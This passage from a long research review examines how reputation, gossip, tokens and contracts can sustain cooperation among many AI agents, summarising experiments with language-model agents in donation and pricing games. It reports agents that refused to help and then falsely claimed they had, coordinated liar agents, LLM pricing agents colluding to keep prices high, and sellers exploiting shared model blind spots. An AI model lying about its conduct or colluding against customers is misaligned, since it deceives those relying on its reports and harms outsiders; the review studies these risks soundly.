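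In Anduin, nobody on the path loses anything if the recommended seller cheats. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) adds such a loss and uses the network to limit payments rather than to rank sellers. Each link has a capacity, which is the amount of money one agent trusts another with. A payment goes through only if the paths from buyer to seller have enough free capacity, and it reserves that capacity until the buyer gives feedback. Good feedback frees the capacity and creates a direct link to the seller worth the amount paid. Bad feedback destroys the reserved capacity along the whole path.

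Suppose only two links run from honest agents to a group of cheaters, each with a capacity of $10. The cheaters can then put at most $20 of honest agents' money at risk at any time, even if they create thousands of new names and trust one another without limit. Zhang and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 of these extra names, called Sybils, and the amount at risk did not change. Under a policy that added up positive ratings, the amount grew in proportion to the number of names.

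A malicious buyer could try to destroy honest agents' capacity with false complaints. But it needs links to reach them, and it can create those links only by paying honest sellers. If paths can have at most six links, the buyer can destroy at most five dollars of capacity between honest agents for each dollar it has paid.

The $20 limit applies at any one moment and does not cap total losses over time. If a buyer gives no feedback before the deadline, the system treats the silence as neutral and frees the capacity. A seller of fake code checks could therefore cheat repeatedly if its buyers discover the fraud after the deadline. Buyers also have a reason to stay silent when a payment runs through other agents, because a complaint destroys part of their own capacity to pay through those agents. Zhang and colleagues assume that honest buyers report anyway.

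The limit also blocks honest trade. Zhang and colleagues tested the system on a network of 1,055 agents built from real Ethereum payments, and it admitted at most half of the payments they tried. No set of paths had enough capacity for 44% of the attempted payments. On larger and denser artificial networks, the system admitted nearly all payments if paths could be long enough. Approving a common payment costs between 4 and 21 cents at recent Ethereum prices, while the median x402 payment in Anduin's data was one cent. The system is therefore better suited to purchases of several dollars than to the smallest ones.

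To start its network, AgentValve relies on a few founding agents that everyone assumes to be honest. A new seller can buy its first capacity from one of them for a nonrefundable fee equal to that capacity. A Sybil must therefore pay a dollar for each dollar this capacity lets it put at risk, but an honest newcomer must pay the same fee.

### Tokens instead of records

Some communities may not need anyone to write reports. If agents give a token to whoever helps them and help only those who give one in return, holding a token is evidence of having helped. Camera, Casari and Bigoni tested this in *Money and Trust among Strangers* (2013). Participants repeatedly chose whether to help an anonymous partner, who changed over time. Without tokens, they cooperated less in large groups than in small ones, although the payoffs from cooperation and the information they received did not depend on group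 size. In other sessions, participants also had tokens with no value of their own, and they began to reward help with a token and to demand one before helping. In those sessions, cooperation stayed stable as group size increased.

A simple model shows why group size need not matter. Suppose agents play the donation game in random pairs, and chance decides who is the donor. Half of the agents hold one token, the rest hold none, and nobody can hold more than one. A donor without a token helps a recipient that has one, and takes the token in return. An agent with a token has a one in four chance per round of spending it on help worth b, and an agent without one has the same chance of earning it at a cost of c. Having a token instead of none is therefore worth (b + c)/(4 − 2δ). A donor is willing to help if the discounted value of the token is at least c, which means

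δ ≥ 4c/(b + 3c).

With b = 5 and c = 1, δ must be at least 0.5, whether there are ten agents or a billion. Agents don't need to know whom they are dealing with, and they gain nothing by changing their names, because a new name comes without a token. This protection disappears if the community gives each newcomer a free token, since a Sybil attacker could then collect as many as it liked by creating new names.

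With tokens, agents miss chances to help each other. In this model, the donor wants a token and the recipient has one in only a quarter of pairs, so agents help each other a quarter as often as they would with reliable public reputations. They would miss fewer chances if each agent could hold several tokens.

The buyer of the code check already pays with money, but the seller can still cheat. A token works as a record of past help only if the agent handing it over can first tell whether it was helped. When the buyer cannot judge the work until later, a seller earns the same token for a fake report as for a real one.

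## What do language-model agents do in these games?

Game theory predicts what agents will do if they choose whatever gives them the highest payoff. Language models learn from human writing about trust, gossip and fairness, so an agent built on one may help, or refuse to help, even when the other choice would give it a higher payoff. To see what these agents do, researchers describe a game to several copies of a model and let them play.

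Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early experiment of this kind. Twelve agents, all built on the same model, started with 10 units each and met in pairs for 12 rounds. The donor in each pair could give away any share of its units, and the recipient received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once. The donor saw how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, how much the agent paired with it in that turn had given before that, and so on, up to three steps back. After the last round, the richest six agents survived and six new ones replaced the others. Each new agent read the survivors' strategies before writing its own. A run lasted ten generations.

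Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over the generations, Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little, and GPT-4o agents became less generous. But two of Claude's five runs failed to build cooperation. In those two, the first generation gave away 44% and 47% of its units on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs a minimum of initial generosity to build cooperation, though five runs are too few to confirm this.

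Information about the recipient's earlier partners seems to have helped. When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, Claude's improvement was weaker and Gemini's disappeared. This fits the theory that a community needs to know whom an agent refused before it can judge the refusal. However, the longer history may instead have helped by showing donors how generous the population was.

In another version, donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's agents ended up richer with this option than without it, although they used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini's agents used it in 14% and ended up poorer.

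The experiment doesn't show that selection caused these changes. Claude may write a more generous strategy whenever it revises another agent's. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem in a different game by adding a condition without selection. The survival rule also worked against generosity, because a donor that gave up one unit so that a rival gained two could lose its place among the richest six.

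### Nine agents and a public message board

Vallinder and Hughes gave every donor an accurate record. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested whether agents could produce the record themselves. In their system, ALIGN, nine agents play the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. Only the two partners see whether the donor helped. The recipient then posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones: praise, neutral comment, mockery, complaint or criticism. Later donors can read every message.

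Each of the 36 possible pairs of the nine agents met once, so an agent could never reward or punish a partner itself, and it was the donor only four times. The instructions described each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, gave it a discount factor δ of 0.99, and told it that the game would continue indefinitely, but the researchers stopped the game after the 36th meeting. They ran the game five times with each of eight models.

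The table shows how often donors helped. Zhu and colleagues class the first four as reasoning models and the rest as chat models. In the last two columns, recipients could post only a 1 or a 0.

| Model | No gossip | Verbal gossip | 1 or 0, agreed meaning | 1 or 0, no agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 56% | 3% |
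| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 36% | 19% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 100% | 87% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 81% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 47% | 26% |

Verbal gossip increased cooperation for every model. To test whether agents were responding to incentives or just to friendly messages, Zhu and colleagues also told the agents exactly when the game would end. The last donor then has no reason to help, so the one before it has none either, and so on back to the start. Even with gossip, the four reasoning models helped at most 2% of the time, while GPT-4o Mini still helped 96% of the time and LLaMA 4 Maverick 54%.

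The experiment also varied δ. If everyone helps agents with a clean record, a donor that helps loses 1 now, gains 5 on its next turn as recipient, loses 1 on the turn after that, and so on. Each pair of turns is worth 5δ − 1, whereas a donor that refuses gets nothing from then on. A donor therefore does at least as well by helping if δ is at least 0.2. With δ at 0.1, DeepSeek Reasoner never helped and o4-mini helped 1% of the time. With δ at 0.5, DeepSeek Reasoner helped 80% of the time and o4-mini 97%. GPT-4o Mini always helped at both values.

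DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini thus behaved much as the theory predicts. Other models' results depended heavily on the instructions. When Zhu and colleagues removed a step in which agents reflect on their experience, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 stopped helping, while Gemini's helping rate rose from 60% to 98%. When they removed a passage about how to find an equilibrium, LLaMA's rate fell from 94% to 58%. The mid-range figures are therefore a poor basis for ranking models.

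Gossip, in the form of reviews, also helped in a market of six sellers and six buyers with payoffs similar to those in the product-choice game. Sellers built on DeepSeek Reasoner supplied high quality 11% of the time without reviews and 99% with them. The share of buyers choosing the more expensive customised product rose from 8% to 95%. But with GPT-4o Mini, reviews raised the share of high-quality products only from 0% to 13%, and no buyer chose the customised version.

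### Do ratings need words?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a 1 or a 0 cannot fully replace verbal gossip. Their evidence is weak for cases where agents agree on what the numbers mean. The largest difference between words and numbers is 33 percentage points, for Qwen3, but with only five runs per condition its standard error is about 28 points. Three models did slightly better with numbers than with words, and DeepSeek Reasoner did equally well with both.

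Agreement about what the signal meant made a much larger difference. Without it, o4-mini's rate fell from 99% to 20%. One of its agents reasoned that helping was a waste because nobody could rely on an undefined signal to bring future help. Language models already know what praise and criticism mean. A market could achieve much the same by publishing a definition of each rating, and a one-bit rating is much easier to store and check than a paragraph.

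### Liars in the group

Zhu and colleagues then added a greedy agent that never helped and never posted messages. The other agents helped it less as it met more partners and they complained about it. This is the simplest case, because every report about the greedy agent is true and unfavorable.

In a harder test, two agents always refused to help, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, honest agents still earned more on average than the two liars, though the liars may have reduced the honest agents' earnings.

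Small groups make this kind of lie easier to spot. An agent that helps a liar and then reads the liar's report that it refused can tell the report is false and distrust the liar's other messages. In a group of nine, each honest agent meets both liars, but among a million, most agents that read a false report would never have dealt with its author. ALIGN also lets only the recipient comment on each meeting, so two liars can't flood the board. ERC-8004, the public registry for rating agents, has no such limit, so one operator can post thousands of ratings.

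Cooperation was more fragile when donors could also post reports about themselves. DeepSeek Reasoner still helped every time and reported honestly, but the rate of helping fell from 94% to 15% with LLaMA 4 Maverick, from 73% to 22% with Kimi-K2, and from 69% to zero with Qwen3. Some agents refused to help and then claimed they had. Zhu and colleagues describe ALIGN as robust to such lies, which is true with some models but clearly not with these three.

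Recipients had little reason to be honest either, since they would never meet the same donor again. The proof that gossip can support cooperation in this game assumes, as Sugaya and Wolitzky's scheme does, that an agent will tell the truth if it gains nothing from lying. Most models praised donors that helped. Reasoning models mostly criticised those that refused, whereas chat models mostly commented neutrally. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mistakenly congratulated a donor that had refused, and Qwen3 mistakenly condemned one that had helped.

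Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that models may have learned their ideas about gossip from human writing. If so, the models' honesty could weaken when developers train them to maximise payoffs.

### Agents that learn to gossip

An experiment by Lin and colleagues gives some reason for this concern. Their learning agent is a small neural network with no knowledge of human language. It learns when to help and how to rate others, while the other agents follow fixed rules. In one test, it faced one agent that always refused to help and another that helped more when both it and its partner had good reputations. Good ratings made the second agent more likely to help, so the learner had a selfish reason to give them.

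When pairs could meet repeatedly, the learner treated and rated the two agents differently, and it earned 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. When each pair met only once, it earned 79%. It still chose whom to help but gave everyone the same rating, because the benefit of rating a partner well had become too indirect for the method to learn from.

This result suggests that large populations may need to reward accurate ratings separately, because agents seldom meet a partner again after rating them. But it comes from one learning method and fixed opponents, and a more capable learner might find the indirect benefit of rating accurately. In populations of 5 to 30 agents, the method remained good at learning whom to help.

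In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) had all agents learn at the same time. Each agent formed opinions by a fixed rule and averaged them with its neighbors' opinions. Wu and Silva varied how far opinions spread, from not at all to the whole population, and found that this affected cooperation. In a game where agents gather apples that stop regrowing once an area is picked bare, gossip led to more sustainable harvesting. However, each agent's reward included its own reputation, so the experiment shows how gossip can guide agents that already care about their reputation. It doesn't show whether agents that care only about apples would come to care about their reputation too.

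### The conflict with contagion

Zhu and colleagues prove that if agents have no public information, refusing to help is the only equilibrium, however patient they are. This is compatible with Kandori and Ellison's finding that anonymous agents can sustain cooperation without records or messages, because the models differ in two assumptions.

The proof assumes that agents respond only to public information when they deal with new partners, so a private refusal can't affect how anyone else behaves. This assumption excludes contagion strategies, in which an agent that has been refused responds by refusing its next partner.

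The other assumption is that no two agents ever meet twice. Nine agents can then have at most 36 meetings, so their game has a known end, and backward induction rules out cooperation. Only an infinite population could play such a game forever, and there the refusals would never reach more than a negligible share of agents. The conclusion is therefore correct for a game without repeat meetings, but it doesn't apply to the case Kandori and Ellison studied, a finite population whose members can meet again by chance.

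ALIGN's runs without gossip don't test contagion either. Six of the eight models never helped anyone, so there was no cooperation for the threat of contagion to sustain. Duffy and Ochs had a similar problem because defection was common in their student groups from the first round.

### How models judge a refusal

Language models may also serve as judges, for example by reading logs and rating the agents in them. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) examined which norms the models would apply. They gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of a donor helping or refusing to help a recipient. The names, the setting and the recipient's reputation varied across descriptions. Each model had to say whether the donor was good or bad.

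All but one of the models generally approved of helping a good recipient and disapproved of refusing one. Most also approved of helping a bad recipient, but they differed on whether refusing one was acceptable. This puts most models between image scoring, which condemns all refusals, and simple standing, which excuses refusals to bad recipients. Newer and larger models tended to be closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, which also condemns helping a bad recipient.

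Pires and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 agents that used the models' norms. With public reputations, a benefit five times the cost and a 1% error rate, cooperation was about 96% under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Llama 3.3 70B's norm therefore did best, but when each agent kept private opinions, it did worst and cooperation fell almost to zero. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which was close to image scoring, produced moderate cooperation in both cases.

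This reversal fits the theory that stern judging spreads disagreement when agents form opinions separately. It also means the people who run a market have to decide whether everyone will share the judge's verdicts before choosing a model as the judge.

Small inconsistencies also matter. GPT-4o's norm was close to simple standing, but the model sometimes approved of refusing a good recipient, and its norm produced little cooperation. Nearly all the models judged the same conduct differently depending on the gender or cultural background that a name suggested, though the setting of the story affected their judgments more.

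Pires and colleagues told four models that their ratings would influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. All four moved towards image scoring, even though, with public reputations, that norm produces less cooperation than simple standing or stern judging.

A model's judgments of other people may differ from its own conduct, so testing both is useful. *SODE* (2026) found that models cooperated more with partners that had better reputations, and that reasoning models were more selective. With no information about reputation, reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and instruction-tuned models 20%. In ALIGN without gossip, by contrast, the reasoning models never helped. Whether reasoning makes a model less cooperative evidently depends on the game and the instructions.

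### When the partner is a group

A refusal is harder to judge when it affects several agents at once. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which three players can each put 1 into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by R and shared equally among all three. If R is 2, each contribution gives every player 2/3, so the contributor loses 1/3 on it but the group gains.

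Wei and colleagues looked for norms that support cooperation and resist invasion by agents that behave differently. A norm in this game specifies an assessment for each of 12 cases: the player is good or bad, the other two are both good, both bad or mixed, and the player contributes or doesn't. They found 128 norms that stayed stable even when R was only 1.1. All 128 follow a rule that Wei and colleagues call "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players should contribute when both others are good, but a good player should not contribute when exactly one of them is bad. This rule fixes five of the 12 assessments and leaves seven open, which gives 2⁷ = 128 norms.

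The rule punishes an innocent player along with the bad one. With R = 2, each contribution that a good player withholds reduces the other good player's payoff by 2/3. But contributing would also give the bad player 2/3, because nobody can exclude it from the pot. If the rule carried over to larger groups, the harm to innocent players would grow quickly. When 1% of agents are bad, all the other players in a player's group are good 98% of the time in a group of three, but only 37% of the time in a group of 100.

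Twelve of the 128 norms also have a tipping point. If too few agents have good reputations, agents with bad reputations rarely get a chance to repair them, and eventually almost every agent has a bad reputation. Pairwise games don't have this problem, because occasional errors in an agent's favor are enough to start a recovery.

Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge actions in the three-player game. They labelled the actions X and Y so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" would not influence the answers, and repeated each case 50 times. With only the basic rules, both models' judgments were close to those of image scoring. When the instructions explained the principles behind the leading eight norms, or the need to resist free riders, the models became more willing to approve a refusal when both other players were bad, but approved it in only a minority of cases when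 one was bad.

Their reluctance is understandable, since the refusal harms an innocent player. But under the model's assumptions, agents that never contribute could invade a population that relied on these judgments.

### Larger groups

Nearly all of these experiments used small groups, partly because every decision requires a call to a model. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoided calling a model for every decision by having each model write a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. They collected 9,216 programs from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. For half of the programs, they instructed the models to act selfishly, and for the other half, to act for the group. The programs could play in groups of up to 256.

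Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and attitude earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and the total payoff was low. This is partly because contributors lose more in larger groups. The game doubles each contribution and splits it equally among the group, so an agent that contributes 1 loses 0.50 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. The agents were also anonymous and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they could not single out free riders. Because the experiment left out reputation, it doesn't show whether reputation fails in large groups.

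Population size and group size can have different effects. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studied groups that must collect enough contributions to avoid a shared loss. When agents copied successful members of a single group, the smallest contributor did best and groups succeeded less often. In a larger population with randomly mixed groups, agents that contributed exactly their fair share did best if the risk was moderate or high. This is probably because the smallest contributor always earns more than others in its own group, but its group may fail.

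*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that the collective biases of language-model agents don't change steadily with group size and can shift abruptly. The paper studied biases rather than cheating, but its findings are another reason to be cautious about extrapolating from nine agents to a million.

### Reputation compared with contracts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reputation with other ways of supporting cooperation. It tested six recent models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. When agents played only once without such support, all six models defected throughout.

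Tewolde and colleagues tested four mechanisms that they proved can support cooperation among rational agents. In the first, the same partners played repeatedly. In the second, reputation, partners changed and agents could see each other's past dealings. The third let agents delegate their choice to a mediator with publicly known rules, and the fourth let them sign contracts that made payments depend on what each agent did. Contracts and mediation worked best in the experiments.

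A simple contract shows why. In their prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose both agents agree that a lone defector must pay its victim 1.5. Each then gets 1.5 if only one defects. An agent whose partner cooperates gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If its partner defects, it gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is now better whatever the partner does, and neither agent has to think about its future reputation.

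Such a contract requires somebody to see what each agent did and enforce the payment. For a fake code check, that is as hard as under escrow. One advantage of reputation is that buyers can still report a fraud they discover after the payment is final.

### From games to deployed agents

ALIGN gave its agents the cost and benefit of helping, the discount factor and the purpose of the game. It also told them that messages about a donor would stay public and might affect how others treated it later. An agent that buys a code check for its principal usually gets only a task and a budget, so it would have to notice for itself that its conduct affects its future trade. The experiments show that some models can respond sensibly to reputation when told why it matters, but they don't show that the models would do so unprompted.

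Models may also look more strategic in familiar games than they are in others. Textbooks discuss the prisoner's dilemma and the donation game at length, and Vallinder and Hughes warn that some models may have seen more of this material in training than others. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, agents don't know the rules of the market they trade in, which makes it harder for them to recall a standard answer.

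Size also creates a practical problem, because each ALIGN agent reads the entire message board. This is easy with 36 messages but impossible in a large market. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping the messages in a database and retrieving only those about the current partner. This would work if the reports were honest. To detect liars, an agent would also have to look up the reporters to learn how reliable each had been.

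A market designer would need to know much more than the cooperation rate, even if that rate were realistic. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) had nine models replay a large experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma on a network. It found that agreement with human behavior at the group level did not carry over to individuals. Two populations with the same cooperation rate may therefore respond very differently to a cheater. Under contagion, for example, deterrence requires more than a share g/(1 + g) of agents to pass defection on. Researchers could directly measure the share that does so by placing a defector in a cooperating group and recording how each victim treats its next partner.

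## Does it matter that many agents run on the same few models?

Two software agents may never interact again, but other agents running on the same two models will keep interacting. Suppose a million agents pair up at random each round, with 90% running on one company's model and 10% on another's. About 90,000 of the 500,000 pairs will then have one agent on each model. If the companies are the real players, they interact repeatedly however many agents there are.

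Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) analyze this possibility in *Who Is Really Playing?*, using a model in which a few providers each advise many clients. A provider is anything whose instructions many agents follow, such as the language model they run on. Clients meet at random, and nobody sees which provider advised the other side. Each provider tries to maximise the total payoff of its own clients.

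### A single round

Their first example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −2 if both cooperate and −4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −5. Adding 4 to each payoff and halving the result gives the usual form, with g = 1 and l = 0.5. One provider advises 90% of the clients on each side of the deal, and the other advises 10%. The table shows the average payoff of a provider's clients under three possible instructions.

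| Instruction to clients | Large provider, if the small one's clients defect | Small provider, if the large one's clients cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| All cooperate | −2.3 | −2 |
| One side cooperates, the other defects | −2.7 | −1.15 |
| All defect | −4 | −0.4 |

The large provider's clients mostly meet one another, so it does best to have them all cooperate, which gives them 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3. The small provider's clients mostly meet cooperators and do best by exploiting them, which gives them 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4. This is the only equilibrium, and in it the small provider's clients do better than the large provider's.

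With these payoffs, this pair of instructions is an equilibrium only if the large provider has at least 60% of the clients. If every provider has less than a quarter, each does best by telling all its clients to defect. Shaki and colleagues also prove that shared advice changes nothing in a single round if each provider advises only one side, such as sellers. Size can also be an advantage, since the larger provider's clients do better in a game that rewards whoever picks the majority's action.

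The large provider cooperates because its instructions determine what happens on both sides of most deals and it counts both payoffs. Its agents don't need to reason that their copies will choose as they do. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of reasoning by telling models how similar their partner was to them, from 0% to 100%, before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. When similarity wasn't mentioned, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. Six models moved from full defection at 0% to full cooperation at 100%, but GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all at 100%. Cooperation that relies on such reasoning would therefore depend heavily on the model.

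### Repeated play between providers

When the game repeats, even the small provider can have a reason to cooperate. Suppose both providers tell their clients to cooperate, so everyone averages −2. If the small provider cheats, its clients gain 1.6 for one round. Both providers then tell their clients to defect for one round before returning to cooperation. The small provider loses 2 in the punishment round, so the threat deters it if δ is at least 0.8.

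The large provider must also be willing to punish, which lowers its payoff by 1.7 because its clients get −4 instead of −2.3. Suppose that if it failed to punish, the small provider would exploit it from then on, reducing its payoff by 0.3 per round. The large provider then prefers to punish if δ is at least 0.85. Neither threshold depends on the number of clients. Also, δ now measures the patience of a provider, which may last for years even if each of its agents lasts for one task.

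With only two providers, each knows that any unexpected defections must come from the other's clients. With three or more, the providers have to work out who cheated. They see the actions in their own clients' games and, because matching is random, can infer what share of all clients on each side defected, but not whose clients those were.

Shaki and colleagues solve this problem with random tests. Suppose providers A, B and C advise 40%, 30% and 30% of clients, and all have agreed to cooperate. They review one provider at a time, starting with A. In about 1% of rounds during its review, A secretly runs a test. It picks an action at random for each side and tells all its clients on that side to play it. When it picks defection, 40% of all clients on that side defect.

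Now suppose B is cheating by telling a sixth of its clients (5% of all clients) to defect. Eventually this coincides with one of A's tests, and 45% of all clients defect. A could not have caused that alone, so the others clear A and review B next.

While B is under review, defections never exceed the 30% that B could cause, so B is never cleared. But they occur in far more than the 1% of rounds that B's tests would cause. If defections occur in more than 3% of the rounds in a review period, A and C punish B by telling their clients to defect for a fixed number of rounds. An honest provider would run about ten tests in a 1,000-round period and would almost never exceed 30 by chance.

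Shaki and colleagues use this method to prove a folk theorem for patient providers. The equilibrium is approximate because a provider can still gain a little by cheating in so few rounds that it stays within the limit or is unlikely to be tested while cheating. Less frequent tests and longer review periods make this gain as small as desired, but they require more patience. Unlike a sequential equilibrium, the theorem's equilibrium doesn't require that providers would want to carry out the punishment after someone cheated.

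Monitoring the total number of defections is much more effective when many agents run on the same few models than in a community of separate agents, where a single cheater can go unnoticed among accidental defections. If a provider with 10% of a million agents told 1% of them to defect, it would add 1,000 defections per round.

Shaki and colleagues deliberately assume an infinite population. In a finite population that plays forever, every pair of agents meets infinitely often, and a proof can rely on those meetings even if they are millions of rounds apart. They cite Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky's folk theorem for anonymous agents as an example. They accept that such proofs are valid but argue that these repeat meetings play no real part in a large market. This is a good reason not to apply that theorem to a million short-lived agents. The objection is weaker against Kandori's contagion strategy,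 which can deter cheating among a million agents that expect to last only about 30 rounds.

### Would providers and clients behave this way?

The model assumes that clients follow their provider's advice. But a client of the large provider in the single-round example would average −0.4 instead of −2.3 if it ignored the advice and defected, and nobody would notice a single client doing so. Shaki and colleagues cite evidence that people often follow AI advice even against their own interests, and they note that software clients may have little capacity to reason independently. An agent whose owner has told it to maximise profit may still work out that it would do better by defecting. Clients could also switch to the small provider. If enough did so to bring the large one's share below 60%, the single-round equilibrium would no longer hold.

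Providers would also have to care about their clients' total payoff. Shaki and colleagues acknowledge that developers currently train models mostly to be useful to each individual user, but suggest that a model could learn a broader strategy from user feedback. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, a client does better by defecting, whatever everyone else does, so feedback from individual clients would train the model to recommend defection.

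Retraining might still make a model's clients act together without anyone planning it. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) model two competing sellers that take pricing advice from the same LLM, whose tendency to recommend high prices changes with retraining. They find that the long-run outcome depends on how closely the LLM's outputs follow this tendency, with competitive pricing the only possible outcome below a critical level.

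If owners set their agents' goals separately, agents on one model are again separate players. In experiments with pricing agents, the amount of cooperation then varied widely between models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put four sellers in a market for 200 periods and told each agent to maximise its own firm's profit. For the sellers, cooperation meant keeping prices high. When all four ran on the same model, they captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly with Claude, 72% with Gemini, 24% with DeepSeek and none with GPT. Sharing a model was therefore not enough to produce cooperation. Mixing models did not reliably prevent it either, since mixed markets as a group did not differ significantly from single-model ones.

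The owners' goals can matter even when the model is the same. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two DeepSeek-R1 agents instructed to be patient raised prices 22% above the competitive level. When one agent had a short horizon instead, the increase was only 10%. In both experiments the same sellers met in every period, so the results provide little evidence about agents that deal with strangers.

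The folk theorem also requires providers to know one another's shares, because otherwise they can't tell how many defections A could have caused alone. Shaki and colleagues extend it to shares that vary at random, provided everyone knows the probabilities. The assumption of only a few providers is realistic. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that most of the 30 agents it examined relied mainly on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. But nine of them let users choose between providers, and 59% of the deployed agents surveyed in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combined several models. It is unclear which provider's share these agents belong to.

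Agents might also be able to tell which model they are dealing with, which would make punishment easier to target. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked models to identify the family that had written an answer. Many recognised their own family more than 90% of the time. This may be partly because they tend to name their own family, since scores that also counted false matches against them were much lower. GPT models, for example, scored 0.37 out of 1 on mathematics answers. Models were worse at identifying other families, especially those released after their own training data ended.

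### Judging alike

Even if providers never act as players, agents that share a model may behave alike. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models and 301 people tasks such as naming a city or a colour. The table shows how often two independent respondents gave the same answer.

| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
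|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the other respondent | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the other respondent | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Telling models that they faced an exact copy made little difference on average. Giving them different personal backgrounds made their answers somewhat more varied, but people were still much better at avoiding the same answer. Giving the same answers could weaken enforcement when agents need to make different choices. If buyers on one model all pick the same few sellers to test, nobody will check the rest.

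Similar judgments should help when agents keep private opinions of one another. Under stern judging with independent errors of 1%, two observers came to disagree about a quarter of the population after each member had been the donor 17 times. If the observers share a model and have 90% of their mistakes in common, the chance that exactly one of them misjudges an act falls from about 2% to 0.2%, and it takes about 173 turns per member to reach the same level of disagreement. Disagreement still eventually approaches one half unless the observers make exactly the same mistakes.

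Copies also have to apply the same norm, and a common developer doesn't guarantee that. Pires and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged donors by very different norms. If only half of an agent's potential partners had updated their model, the agent could therefore lose its good reputation with half of them by refusing to help a cheater. Models also differ in consistency. Grok 2's judgments varied far more from story to story than Claude 3.5 Haiku's.

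### Making the same mistakes

Agreement is harmful when the shared judgment is wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one dataset and 60% in another, about twice the baseline or more. More accurate models had more errors in common. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, cautions that such comparisons depend on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions are tested. If a question is misleading, even unrelated models may choose the same wrong answer.

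Whatever its cause, this overlap limits what a community gains from asking several judges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%. A rating body whose members all use similar models could have the same problem.

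Models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If their errors are equally large, averaging three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 reduces the error as much as averaging about 1.2 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, it is equivalent to averaging about 2.1 independent ones.

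A cheater can exploit shared blind spots. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that agents built on a few similar models may share biases and security vulnerabilities. Suppose a seller finds a fake code check that one model accepts as real. It can sell the fake to every buyer on that model, and none of them will complain, so neither gossip nor ratings will expose it. Buyers on a different model might notice, so a community has a reason to want some variety in the models used by the agents that write its records.

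A shared fault can also make many agents defect at once. Simple standing with b = 2 and c = 1, for example, stops working once half of the population always defects. Independent faults that affect 1% of a million agents would stay far below that limit. But if 60% of the agents run on one model, a faulty update to that model could push the share of defectors past half in a day, and agents on the other models would then earn more by defecting too.

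## Could the same enforcement hold together agents acting against outsiders?

A payoff table lists payoffs only for the players in the game, so if two sellers cooperate by keeping their prices high, it includes their profits but not the harm to their customers. A folk theorem shows which outcomes patient players can sustain among themselves, and a cartel's high price can be one of those outcomes.

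Reputation systems are just as neutral, because the community chooses which acts earn a bad label. A group of sellers could use simple standing but add a rule that a member also gets a bad label if it deals fairly with an outsider, for instance by charging a competitive price.

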